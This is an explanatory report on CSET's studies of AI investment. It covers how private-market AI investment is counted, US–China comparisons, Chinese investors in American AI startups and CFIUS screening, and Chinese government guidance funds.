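# CSET's research on global AI investment and Chinese capital

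## How CSET counts investment in AI companies, and the totals it found

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), CSET aims to give decision-makers analysis of what emerging technologies mean for security. Since 2020 its researchers have published a series of studies on how much money is invested in artificial intelligence (AI) companies worldwide, how often Chinese investors buy into American AI companies and American investors into Chinese ones, and how the Chinese state uses public money to steer private funds. The studies bear on how tightly governments should control investment between the United States and China.

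The first count, *Tracking AI Investment*, appeared in September 2020. In it, Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang begin with the shift from government to private development of strategic technology. Governments drove the early work on nuclear energy and computer networks and supported foundational research on AI, but by 2020 they mostly relied on private companies for AI software and the people who write it. Governments that want to influence AI therefore have to act on a market, through subsidies, export controls or inbound screening (reviewing foreign investment in domestic companies), and they can do harm if they misjudge who funds that market and where.

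Published estimates of AI investment varied widely, which made misjudgement easy. In July 2018 Axios (2018) reported, from a study by China's Tsinghua University, that two-thirds of global AI investment was going to China. ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* gave Chinese startups a much narrower lead for 2017, with $4.9 billion from 19 deals against $4.4 billion from 155 deals for American startups. China Money Network (2018), which tracks Chinese startups, counted $27.7 billion for Chinese AI startups that year, nearly six times ABI's figure. That is also well above the $16.8 billion that the research firm CB Insights counted for AI startups worldwide in 2017, as VentureBeat (2020) reported. Gaps this large come mostly from differences in definitions.

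### What goes into the count

A young company with little revenue usually raises money by selling shares in itself (equity). Each sale is called a funding round, often with several investors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the usual sequence in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* (2026). Seed money pays for a prototype, a "Series A" round pays for growth once the idea has been shown to work, and rounds from Series B onward pay for expansion. The sequence ends with an exit, when the company lists on a stock exchange, merges, is sold or goes bankrupt. Venture capital is investment in new companies with high growth potential. Private equity is the broader business of buying stakes in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. In mergers and acquisitions, one company buys or combines with another.

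CSET adds all three and calls the sum private-market investment. It leaves out loans, grants, crowdfunding, all investment in publicly listed companies, and anything a company spends from its own funds, such as a research budget or a new data centre. The total therefore excludes the billions that Alphabet or Alibaba can spend on their own AI projects, though it includes any shares they buy in private startups.

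The omitted sums are very large. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Capital Group that major American technology companies made $425 billion of capital investments in 2025 and major Chinese ones made $57 billion. The American figure is larger than the OECD's total for AI venture capital worldwide that year.

A second distinction, between how much an investor contributed to a deal and whether it participated at all, matters for every cross-border figure CSET has published. Suppose a Chinese AI company raises $100 million from ten investors, one of them an American fund that puts in $2 million. Totals by country of company count the $100 million once, under China. The American fund's contribution is $2 million, but a tally of deals with American participation includes one deal worth $100 million. If another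 of the ten investors is Japanese, the Japanese tally includes the same $100 million, so such tallies can't be added across investor countries.

CSET measures investors' participation in funding rounds because it can't add up the money from any one country. Investors rarely disclose how much each of them put into a round, as *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's data project, explains.

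### The choices behind a total

The term "AI company" has no agreed definition. For the 2020 report, the researchers searched business descriptions in two commercial databases, Crunchbase and Refinitiv, for AI-related keywords and keyword combinations. This method is easy to carry out and repeat, but its results depend on what somebody happened to write about a company.

CSET examined that weakness a few months later. In *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021) used language models built by the firm Amplyfi to extract organisations linked to AI in 235,000 Chinese-language documents, mostly technology news and web search results. Human reviewers checked a subsample and found 888 real companies. Of these, 97% appeared in Crunchbase or in PEData, a Chinese equivalent, but only 21% had an AI label or description in either. The reviewers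 then drew 40 of the 704 unlabelled companies at random and judged that 28 were Chinese companies with meaningful AI activity.

It is harder to say how much investment such a gap leaves out. The models did not distinguish AI startups from old firms with one AI feature, and the companies they identified included the television maker Sichuan Changhong. Few analysts would want to count all of Changhong's funding as AI investment. Arnold and colleagues expected the databases to be highly incomplete for American companies too. If the gaps are similar in size for both countries, comparisons between them are more reliable than the totals, but the 2021 test covered only China.

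Many deals have no published price. CSET reports the sum of the published amounts as "disclosed value" and then makes a second, larger estimate that includes the undisclosed deals. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, the methodology for a later tool that builds on the 2020 report, describes a procedure that assigns each undisclosed deal the median amount of rounds at a similar stage, in the same country and year. A German Series A round from 2021 with no stated amount would get the middle value of the German Series A rounds from that year that did state one. Using the median keeps a few very large rounds from inflating the estimates. According to the OECD, the mean AI venture deal in 2025 was $35.8 million, while the median was $5 million. The procedure still assumes that companies that don't disclose amounts resemble those that do, and there is no obvious way to check this.

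Including mergers changes what the total measures as well as its size. In a venture round, the money normally goes to the company, which can spend it on engineers and computers, but in an acquisition it goes to the previous owners. A total that includes both is therefore a better indication of how highly buyers value AI companies than of how much those companies have to spend.

CSET assigns a company to the country where it is headquartered, and a fund to the country where its managing firm is headquartered. An investment firm based in San Francisco therefore counts as American even if most of the money it manages is Chinese.

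### The totals for 2019

Using these definitions, Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang found that privately held AI companies attracted nearly $40 billion in disclosed investment in 2019, across more than 3,100 deals. American companies received $25.2 billion of it, or 64%, in 1,412 deals. They thought undisclosed deals could make both the American and world markets twice as large as the public data indicated. They rated their confidence in each finding, and had "moderate to high" confidence that the United States had the largest market.

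CB Insights counted $26.6 billion in funding for AI startups in the same year, across over 2,200 deals. CSET also included private equity and mergers, which probably explains much of the difference.

Arnold gave the leading countries' figures in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, an article he adapted from the report:

| Country of company | Disclosed value, 2019 | Including estimates for undisclosed deals | Deals |
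|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $25.2bn | $47.5bn | 1,412 |
| China | $5.4bn | $7.2bn | 297 |
| Israel | $3.1bn | $5.6bn | 141 |
| United Kingdom | $1.7bn | $2.6bn | 259 |
| Canada | $0.9bn | $1.6bn | 129 |

Including estimates of undisclosed value nearly doubles the American total but adds only a third to the Chinese one, which widens the American lead from 4.6:1 to 6.6:1. Mergers are a likely reason for the difference. Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang judged, with moderate confidence, that mergers outside China may have been worth more than venture capital from 2015 to 2019, though that judgement rests on estimated prices for undisclosed mergers. Counting mergers significantly cuts Chinese companies' share of the market, and they suggested that Chinese restrictions on foreign investment may play a part. The American lead in venture capital alone is therefore probably smaller than the table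 shows.

The report also explains the headlines of 2018. China's market roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 by disclosed value and then, in the authors' words, fell back to "near-2015 levels" (moderate to high confidence). That phrase understates the growth that remained, since Brookings reports that disclosed investment in China rose 71% between 2015 and 2019. That growth rate implies about $3.2 billion for 2015 and roughly $16 billion for the 2017 peak, which falls between ABI's figure and China Money Network's. Arnold thought the boom had prompted many of the claims that China was ahead, but the market was already shrinking by the time Axios ran its story.

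A single year can also understate Chinese investment relative to American investment. Arnold published the combined 2015–2019 share of each country's investment that went to security companies. Those shares imply that Chinese AI companies received a little over $40 billion in disclosed investment over the five years, about half the American total. In 2019 alone, they received less than a quarter of the American total.

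Companies in the United States accounted for a steadily falling share of the world's deals, though they stayed well ahead in value. The number of American deals grew 36% over the period, compared with 178% in India and 347% in Japan, which both started from low bases. The report also found that Chinese investors played a minor role outside China.

What the companies did with AI also differed by country (moderate confidence). Most worked on transportation, business services or general-purpose tools. Investment in China tended to go to transportation, arts and leisure, and "security and biometrics", a category that includes facial recognition. From 2015 to 2019, security and biometrics received 13% of disclosed investment in Chinese AI companies and 7% in American ones. The Chinese total was $5.6 billion across 50 deals and the American total was $6.1 billion across 399, so a few very large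 rounds must account for most of the Chinese money. Companies that made products specifically for military, public safety or other government use received about 1% of disclosed investment in the United States and less elsewhere. This was the only finding in which the authors had high confidence.

Arnold advised policymakers, "Don't panic about China." He worried that overestimating China's position would lead to rushed or overbroad rules.

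### From a report to a running series

The 2020 dataset stopped in late 2019. In August 2022 CSET turned the work into a public dashboard, the Country Activity Tracker, which covers research papers and patents as well as investment. CSET staff update it regularly. Investment data now come from Crunchbase alone. CSET also widened its definition of an AI company. At launch, a company qualified if it matched CSET's keyword search, if Crunchbase tagged it as an AI company, or if another CSET database credited it with at least one AI paper or AI patent. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the current documentation, refers to two criteria instead of three and still calls the approach "deliberately broad".

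As more businesses use AI, or mention it in their descriptions, a broad definition makes more of the ordinary venture market count as "AI investment", even if investors haven't changed what they fund. Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang already listed "AI hype" among their sources of uncertainty in 2020.

Many readers now find the series through Our World in Data, a website that charts public datasets. Its *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024) covered 2013 to 2023. The following year's edition, *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025), labelled the figures as estimates, and the current one, *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), covers 2016 to 2025. Deals without a published amount typically make up around 40% of the total, and CSET estimates their value. In the 2020 report, such estimates made up 47% of the American figure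 and 24% of the Chinese one.

Our World in Data also converts the amounts into 2021 dollars using American consumer prices. No price index exists for the particular things AI companies buy, so the adjusted figures measure the money's general purchasing power, not how much computing it paid for. The current chart's 2019 value is not comparable with the $25.2 billion or $47.5 billion in the original report, and a trend line between them would be misleading, because of the wider definition, the single database, the late-reported deals and the inflation adjustment.

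### The gap in 2025, by two other trackers

Stanford University's annual AI Index put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, as Lee reports. The OECD counted $194 billion in the United States and $13.9 billion in China that year, out of a world total of $258.7 billion.

| Tracker | Year | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
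| CSET's 2020 report, disclosed | 2019 | Venture capital, private equity, mergers | $25.2bn | $5.4bn | 4.6 |
| CSET's 2020 report, with estimates | 2019 | The same | $47.5bn | $7.2bn | 6.6 |
| OECD | 2025 | Venture capital | $194bn | $13.9bn | 14 |
| Stanford AI Index | 2025 | Venture capital and private equity | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |

Both trackers show the United States much further ahead in 2025 than CSET found in 2019. They give different sizes for that lead, and differences in what they count explain only part of the discrepancy. The OECD counts only venture capital and takes its deals from Preqin, a British data firm. According to its methodological note, *Preqin data*, AI companies are selected using Preqin's own categories together with keywords such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". Stanford uses data from Quid and includes only companies that have raised more than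 $1.5 million, according to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026). It also counts private equity, which would help explain why its US figure is $92 billion higher than the OECD's.

But private equity should raise the Chinese figure too, and Stanford's figure for China is the lower of the two. Some of the difference must therefore come from which companies each supplier covers and which it labels as AI. The 2021 test by Arnold and colleagues gives good reason to suspect that databases of this kind miss Chinese AI companies, though it did not examine Preqin or Quid, and the size of the omission is unknown. Some of China's AI funding also comes from the state, partly through the government guidance funds that CSET has studied separately.

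How companies are classified can change the US total by even larger amounts. Of the OECD's world total for 2025, $109.3 billion went to AI firms in IT infrastructure and hosting. CSET and the OECD both exclude data centres that Microsoft builds with its own money, but a private company that sells shares to build data centres can qualify as an AI firm, in which case its whole funding round is counted.

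A few large deals now account for much of every total. The five largest of 2025 came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the OECD's total, and deals above $1 billion made up almost half. CSET assigns each deal to the year it was announced, so a very large funding round announced in January instead of December can change a country's apparent trend. Our World in Data warns readers about such swings.

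Very large funding rounds affect the number of deals less than the total amount invested, and in China both measures moved in the same direction. PitchBook, another data firm, reports in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) that Chinese AI venture deals fell from 1,408 in 2021 to 917 in 2024, then rose to just over 1,000 in 2025. It contrasts this with the United States, where large financings for developers of general-purpose AI models kept increasing the total value of deals.

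Lee cites PitchBook data that put global AI venture funding at $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the OECD's total for all of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion of that. Chinese AI startups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the same quarter, up 185% from a year earlier and more than either Stanford or the OECD recorded for China in all of 2025. Lee cautions that the Chinese and global figures use different methodologies, so part of the increase may come from how investment was counted.

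## Chinese investors in American AI companies

American AI companies also take money from abroad, and US officials have worried most about investors from China. Even without controlling a startup, an investor with a small stake may get a board seat, see technical information that outsiders can't, or have some say over whom the startup works with.

### The worry about minority stakes

Brown and Singh (2018) made an influential version of this argument in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, written for DIUx, the US Defense Department's unit for working with commercial technology companies. They argued that Chinese investors were gaining experience with AI, robotics and similar technologies at the same rate as American investors. They also argued that Chinese investment can do harm even if no technology leaks, because the Defense Department may become unable to buy from a startup that has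 taken Chinese money.

Chinese policy documents give the worry some basis. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang 2019), another CSET study, quotes the AI development plan that China's State Council (its cabinet) issued in July 2017. The plan calls for making overseas mergers, equity investments and venture capital investments easier. Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices that bring foreign AI technology to China are legal, and that many of the transfers, possibly most, are not monitored by anyone outside China.

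A government can want technology without its country's investors going out to fetch it. MacroPolo's *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018) objected that Brown and Singh had inferred the link. China wants American technology, Chinese funds buy into American startups, and so the funds must be part of the plan. The article found no example in their study of Beijing directing a venture deal. The study did reprint a chart of five state-backed funds, but these were among the least active Chinese investors in Silicon Valley. The author heard from people there that such funds lacked the contacts to get into good deals. (He had also worked with Kai-Fu Lee, whose firm Sinovation Ventures was one of those Brown and Singh named.)

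Quixey, a Silicon Valley startup whose software searched inside apps, is the closest the study comes to a detailed case. Alibaba was a large investor in Quixey and also one of its most important customers. By Brown and Singh's account, Alibaba refused to pay for custom work, then used the resulting cash shortage to negotiate favourable financing terms, which left it better placed to buy the company or its technology. Alibaba's leverage came at least as much from being a customer as from its shares, so it's doubtful that screening the investment would have helped.

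### CFIUS and the 2018 law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a Treasury-led group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or refer the deal to the president, who can block it. Until 2018 it could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business, which left out minority stakes and many joint ventures. Filing was voluntary, though CFIUS could open a review without one. It handled about 150 deals a year when Brown and Singh wrote.

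Congress widened CFIUS's powers with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. Senator John Cornyn, who introduced the bill with Senator Dianne Feinstein, cited the DIUx study as an inspiration, according to MacroPolo. CFIUS can now review a non-controlling investment in a company that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the investor gains access to non-public technical information, a seat on the board (even as an observer), or a part in important decisions. Purely passive stakes remain exempt from review. Filing is still voluntary for most deals, but the law made it compulsory for some.

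### How often Chinese investors take part

Brown and Singh's best-known figure measures the full value of deals that Chinese investors joined, which was much more than those investors contributed. Using CB Insights data, they found that Chinese investors took part in 271 American venture deals in 2015. The deals were worth $11.5 billion, or 16% of a $72 billion market. They estimated that Chinese investors contributed $3–4 billion of that, or 4–6% of the market. Their summary describes the 16% as a share of deals, but it is a share of deal value.

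Brown and Singh counted 81 AI financings with Chinese participation between 2010 and October 2017, which raised about $1.3 billion. Hannas and Chang cite a far larger figure, also from CB Insights, of 641 investments worth $19 billion between 2012 and mid-2017. That number of investments is more than half the number of deals with Chinese investors that Brown and Singh found across all industries. Hannas and Chang's figure also covers robotics and virtual reality, but adding those fields to Brown and Singh's total brings it to only about $3.6 billion. The two counts must be based on very different definitions of an AI company.

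CSET's 2020 report, which used one definition throughout, found with moderate confidence that disclosed Chinese investors took part in 2% of investments in US AI companies in 2019 (roughly 28 of 1,412), down from a peak of 5% in 2016. CSET also found no sign that Chinese investors abroad sought out defence-relevant AI companies more than other investors did, but it had only low to moderate confidence in this, its lowest rating for any of the main findings.

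The 2018 law probably doesn't explain much of the decline. Across the whole American venture market, the value of deals with Chinese participation had already fallen by nearly half between 2015 and 2016. MacroPolo pointed to China's controls on money leaving the country, followed by the political backlash in the United States. *Foreign Investment Law Does Not Deter Chinese Investing* (Kaufman, 2019) noted that the US government still hadn't defined the law's specifics in October 2019, and Chinese investors were still putting money into American startups and venture funds.

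In *From China to San Francisco*, a few months after the 2020 report, CSET's Kagan, Gelles and Arnold (2021) looked more closely at prominent startups. They combined lists of promising AI companies that Forbes and CB Insights published in 2019 and 2020, and kept the privately held American companies with no more than 5,000 employees, which left 177 "top" AI startups. They compared these with 151 top startups in other industries, taken from similar lists, and with all 3,029 American startups that Crunchbase tagged as AI. In September 2020 they extracted the companies' investors and funding rounds from Crunchbase, leaving out mergers, loans and grants. Most of the investments dated from 2017 or later.

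| Measure | Top AI startups | Top non-AI startups | All AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors located in China | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Startups with at least one Chinese investor | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Rounds with at least one Chinese investor | 8% (58 of 679) | 6% (41 of 671) | 5% (328 of 6,627) |
| Money raised in those rounds | 15% ($3bn of $21bn) | 15% ($5bn of $31bn) | 12% ($7bn of $55bn) |

Foreign investors made up 24% of all investors in the top AI startups. The largest group was in China, which had about twice as many as either Japan or the United Kingdom.

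The 20% figure and the 2% figure from the 2020 report are both correct, but they can be quoted selectively, the first to make Chinese capital look important and the second to play it down. Of the 919 investors in the top AI startups whose location Kagan and colleagues knew, about 50 were Chinese, which gives the 5%. They took part in 58 of the 679 rounds, or 8%. Their share of rounds can be larger than their share of investors because a round usually has several investors.

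The startups averaged nearly four funding rounds each, and a startup counts toward the 20% if any of its rounds included a Chinese investor. If the 58 rounds with Chinese investors had been spread randomly across the companies, about 29% of startups would have had a Chinese investor. The actual figure is lower because Chinese investors returned to some of the same companies. The 58 rounds make up a larger share of the money than of all rounds because they were bigger, averaging roughly $50 million compared with less than $30 million for the others. The $3 billion includes everything that American and other investors put into those 58 rounds.

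The 2% figure covers a single year and is a share of all disclosed deals in US AI companies, including mergers. The most comparable figure in the table is the 5% of rounds for all AI startups, which covers many years, including the 2016 peak.

Kagan and colleagues concluded that Chinese investors were disproportionately interested in AI. The Chinese share of investors was higher in top AI startups (5%) than in other top startups (2%), but the share of money was 15% in both groups. About 20% of the top AI startups had a Chinese investor, compared with 13% of the others. Kagan and colleagues call this difference statistically significant in one endnote, but report in another that only being a "top" startup, not AI focus, affected whether a startup had a Chinese investor. A simple test on the approximate counts (35 of 177 startups against 20 of 151) also shows no statistically significant difference.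 Chinese investors clearly preferred prominent startups. The evidence that they preferred AI startups among these comes mostly from the number of Chinese investors in each company, which is heavily influenced by a few unusual companies.

### Which companies are American, and which investors are Chinese

Pony.ai, a self-driving car company that launched in China and California at the same time, had 13 Chinese investors out of 22. TuSimple, which worked on self-driving trucks, had 10 out of 15, and the chip designer Kneron had 5 out of 8. TuSimple and Kneron both split their operations between China and the United States. No other top AI startup had more than two Chinese investors.

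The brief's figures imply about 68 pairings of a Chinese investor with a top AI startup, and 28 of those involve these three companies. Excluding these companies would lower the share of startups with a Chinese investor only from 20% to about 18%, but it would reduce the average number of Chinese investors per startup by about two-fifths. The share of money might also fall considerably, though Kagan and colleagues give no amounts by company.

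These companies may not belong in the count. Kagan and colleagues treated Pony.ai as American because of its headquarters, while Hannas and Chang had used it as an example of "Chinese or China-invested" companies with a presence in the United States. Brown and Singh worried that Chinese investors would gain access to technology they couldn't otherwise reach. A company with engineers in China from the start is a different case, and its Chinese investors may simply be backing a local business.

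Investors are also hard to classify by country. Brown and Singh counted Hong Kong as part of China, as did Kagan and colleagues. This made Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, a Chinese investor. It had backed three of the top AI startups. Sequoia Capital China, then the Chinese arm of a Californian firm, also counted as Chinese and had backed three.

CSET's counts miss some Chinese money. A venture fund raises most of its capital from outside investors, called limited partners, who usually have no say in which startups it funds. Danhua Capital was based in Palo Alto and had dozens of American startups in its portfolio, and according to Foreign Policy the Chinese government backed it. CSET would still count it as American because of its headquarters. An opinion piece in The Hill described Chinese limited partners in American funds as a blind spot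 for CFIUS as well. CSET acknowledged in its 2020 report that it might underestimate Chinese activity because it counted only disclosed investors and classified them by headquarters.

Other errors overstate Chinese investment. Sinovation is based in China, but MacroPolo pointed out that most of the limited partners in its US funds were American organisations. Brown and Singh described Hax, which helps hardware startups build prototypes in Shenzhen, as a Chinese venture firm that took part in nearly half of all deals with Chinese investors from 2014 to 2016. European entrepreneurs founded and ran Hax with money from SOSV, a global venture firm. If Brown and Singh's totals include those deals, their count of Chinese activity in those years could be almost double the correct figure.

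Even a perfect count would give every deal equal weight, though one stake in a company with a militarily important technology could do more harm than the other 57 rounds combined. The 2020 report makes this point. It says that some Chinese investors clearly do invest abroad to extract sensitive technology, and describes finding those deals as a search for "needles in the haystack".

### The case for compulsory filings

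In 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, proposed compulsory CFIUS filings for all Chinese and Russian investments in American AI companies. It considered this necessary to protect early-stage startups from "adversarial capital". The evidence is stronger for some of the proposal's premises than for others.

There is good evidence that the Chinese state regards investment as a way to acquire AI technology, since the 2017 plan openly endorses it. It is much less certain whether private investors act on the state's wishes. Brown and Singh took the fact that a third of Chinese venture deals were seed investments as a sign that the investors wanted an early look at new technology. But seed deals are common among venture investors of every nationality, so the figure means little without a comparison with other investors. Kagan and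 colleagues couldn't tell whether the investors in their data wanted profits, technology or both. They suggested checking which corporate investors had state backing or military contracts, and whether foreign investors favoured earlier rounds than domestic ones.

The commission also assumed that the existing system let risky deals through. Kagan and colleagues reported that the government had used CFIUS to block only five investments in 30 years. Screening may have been weak, but investors may also have withdrawn deals they expected the government to block, so the number of blocked deals doesn't show whether risky ones got through.

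CSET also warned in its 2020 report against "unduly disrupting" the wider market while looking for harmful deals. By CSET's count, the paperwork would be modest, with about 28 extra filings for 2019 if nobody had already filed, compared with the 150 or so deals that CFIUS was reviewing each year before the 2018 law. The effect on startups would be wider, because reviewing one investor can delay a whole funding round, and rounds with Chinese investors supplied 15% of the top AI startups' money. MacroPolo was more concerned about losing connections than losing funding, which Silicon Valley has plenty of. Investors with links to Shenzhen help small American companies reach its factories and engineers, and entrepreneurs told MacroPolo that a week of work there was worth a month in the United States.

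The strongest reason to doubt a compulsory filing rule is that it depends on investors identifying themselves as Chinese, and those with something to hide are the least likely to do so. A rule broad enough to catch every fund with a Chinese limited partner would produce far more filings than CSET's count implies, and most would concern investors with no access to the startup's technology. CSET's figures make compulsory filing look manageable, but they give little reason to expect it to identify the deals that matter.

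### Inbound screening since 2025

The Trump administration's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 is stricter toward China than the 2018 law. It directs the government to use CFIUS and other legal tools to restrict China-affiliated investment in strategic sectors, including technology. It still welcomes passive stakes from any country, and it promises faster reviews for investors from allied countries that keep their distance from America's adversaries. American investment in China falls under separate rules.

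The faster reviews are to come through the Known Investor Program, which the Treasury announced in May 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program and Additional Process* (2026). CFIUS would collect and check information about a foreign investor before the investor files a particular deal. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes a confidential pilot that CFIUS first ran with a sample of frequent filers. CFIUS then asked for public comments in February 2026. Joining is voluntary, and it doesn't guarantee an outcome or remove any duty to file. Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an American official expected the program to start the following year.

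The programme bears directly on hidden ownership because the US Treasury intends to make an investor's independence from foreign adversaries a central part of the assessment. It has proposed that participants disclose their investment partners in adversary countries, their business there, foreign government subsidies, and where they source hardware and software, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. CFIUS would then learn things about a European fund's Chinese connections that no commercial database records, but only if the fund volunteers. The law firm Pillsbury expects the programme to benefit mainly frequent filers from countries that CFIUS already considers low-risk.

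Public data on Chinese stakes in American AI companies haven't kept up with these changes. CSET's *In & Out of China*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the United States had stronger AI investment ties to China than Australia, India or Japan did. It also found that Chinese investors were increasingly turning to promising AI companies in other regions. None of these counts covers the very large American funding rounds of 2025 and 2026. If Chinese investors stayed out of those rounds, the share of money raised in rounds they joined will have fallen far below 15%, even if they still back as many startups as before.

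## Chinese government guidance funds

Inside China, the state invests openly, largely through government guidance funds, whereas it is often hard to tell whether a Chinese investor in an American startup is acting for the state. Guidance funds are public-private investment funds meant both to earn a return and to serve industrial policy. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) tried to establish how well the funds meet each goal. CSET published the study in March 2021 with a shorter companion paper, *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021).

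### How a guidance fund works

A government agency, usually a local or provincial one, creates a guidance fund, sets a fundraising target and pays part of it from its own budget, commonly 20 to 30%. It then looks for other investors to supply the rest, known in Chinese documents as "social capital". To attract them, the agency may give up its own interest payments or agree to absorb their losses.

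Most guidance funds have the same structure as ordinary venture funds, with limited partners who supply the money and a general partner who chooses the investments. The general partner may be a body set up by the agency, a state-owned investment company or a professional firm. It can invest directly in companies, factories and industrial parks, or put money into other funds ("sub-funds") whose managers choose the companies. Officials often also have a say in the investments. In a 2019 survey by Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm, government departments had final approval over investments at 29% of guidance funds.

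Suppose a city announces a 10 billion yuan AI fund and pays in 2.5 billion. State-owned companies and banks add 3.5 billion before fundraising stalls. The manager puts 1 billion into a sub-fund, which spends 100 million on shares in a startup. A newspaper could accurately describe this as a 10 billion yuan fund, although only 100 million has reached a company.

A guidance fund differs from a subsidy because it buys shares and can get its money back. Unlike an ordinary venture fund, it often has to invest in a particular province or technology, even if returns are better elsewhere. A sovereign wealth fund usually invests a country's savings, often abroad, whereas guidance funds invest mostly at home and depend on money from outside investors.

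These distinctions are not always clear. Weifang, a city in Shandong province, set up a fund to help a local gearbox maker build a production line, and the head of the city's finance bureau called this a success. The fund supplied 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt, so the company would have to repay almost 90% of the support.

### The documents and the totals

Luong and colleagues used only Chinese-language sources, reviewing hundreds of documents, mostly from November 2014 to November 2020, including policies, audit reports, news stories, interviews and blogs. They graded the sources by how closely each reflected the authorities' official position. They classed the National Audit Office and the People's Daily as authoritative; state-sponsored newspapers and journals as quasi-authoritative; and private research firms and independent media as non-authoritative. The grades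 don't measure accuracy. An official newspaper is good evidence of what the leadership wants from the funds, but a private consultancy may describe the funds' problems more frankly.

This method is better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. A fund manager's complaint about bureaucrats shows that some funds suffer from interference, but not how many. The study relies mainly on government audits and Zero2IPO's data to measure how widespread problems are.

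Zero2IPO counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020. They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). These figures cover every industry the funds support, from biotechnology to farming, so they don't measure Chinese spending on AI.

Most of the funds were young. Their number grew rapidly between 2015 and 2018, when the central government promoted them, regulation was loose and local officials copied one another. New limits on other kinds of local spending also contributed, so some of the money probably replaced older forms of support. Many funds were still raising capital in 2020, so the gap between the 4.76 trillion yuan raised and the 11 trillion yuan target doesn't by itself show that they had failed.

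### What the auditors found

The audits are stronger evidence. The National Audit Office reported that 14 provinces had left unused 84% of the venture capital they raised between 2009 and the end of 2014. In a later spot check published in 2018, it found that 6 of 36 venture guidance funds had never made an outside investment.

A 2016 audit covered 235 funds in 16 provinces. Luong and colleagues translate its main finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital". Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (The China Quarterly, 2023), instead take the audit to mean that private capital made up 15% of the money raised. "Funds" in the translation could mean organisations or money, but "in place" fits money better. If Wei and colleagues are right, public money supplied about 85% of the capital, far more than intended under the guidance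 fund model.

Guidance funds also favoured mature companies, although many had a mandate to support young ones. A state financial newspaper reported in 2018 that about 6% of their investments were at the seed stage and 19% at the start-up stage, while 42% went to expanding companies and 31% to mature ones. Officials responsible for public assets had good reason to avoid risky start-ups, and a 2011 regulation helped them do so by letting a company with 300 employees count as a start-up.

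The economist Guan Qingyou argued that guidance funds could hardly take part in fast-growing AI companies' deals because the funds' application cycles were too long. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, for example, raised more than 3.5 billion yuan in four months in 2017. Zero2IPO found that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies, and that some managers chose projects that barely met the funds' criteria.

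### Who supplies the social capital

"Social capital" means any money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and banks, according to a translator's note in CSET's English version of the General Office of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). Many commentators mistakenly treat it as another term for private money.

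China's national fund for the chip industry, created in 2014, shows how much depends on the definition. Luong and colleagues quote a 2018 commentary that lists the main shareholders in its first phase:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 25.95% |
| China Development Bank Capital | 23.07% |
| China National Tobacco | 14.42% |
| Beijing E-Town | 7.21% |
| China Mobile | 7.21% |

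The ministry supplied about 26% of the fund's capital and other investors supplied the rest, which on paper is how a guidance fund should look. The fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, above its target of 120 billion, according to Wei and colleagues. But all the outside investors named in the commentary were state-owned, and according to the commentary, no private capital had taken part.

This weakens one of the main arguments for guidance funds, that investors with their own money at stake will hold managers to account. State-owned investors may not, according to Xu Lin, a former senior development official, because they can say they were following government policy if a guidance fund loses their money. They may take the blame for losses in a private fund, which also makes it harder for private funds to raise money. A 2014 academic study found that guidance funds crowded out other capital in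 provinces where the venture market was already mature.

### Better than a subsidy?

Luong and colleagues concluded that many guidance funds were badly conceived and run. They traced much of the waste to conflicts between the Communist Party's aims and the profit motive, and between national technology goals and local governments' wish for quick growth. They argued that experience alone won't fix these conflicts.

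They still warned against dismissing the model. Some of the more disciplined funds had raised and invested large sums, and more funds were hiring professional managers. Local governments were also correcting mistakes. Shenzhen published a list of 25 sub-funds it had removed from its programme in 2019, and Qingdao loosened its local-investment requirement in 2020.

CSET's case for guidance funds rests on comparing them with alternatives such as giving cash to favoured companies or owning them outright. The full study calls guidance funds "very likely better" than these traditional policies, while the companion paper says "probably better". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because neither paper measures how well the traditional policies performed. Some of the sources that praise the funds are officials who ran them.

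The comparison is also more convincing for some funds than for others. A fund with a professional manager and private investors could plausibly choose companies better than a ministry would. If bureaucrats run a fund, state-owned companies finance it and the sponsor covers any losses, the fund differs little from a subsidy.

### The indicators since 2021

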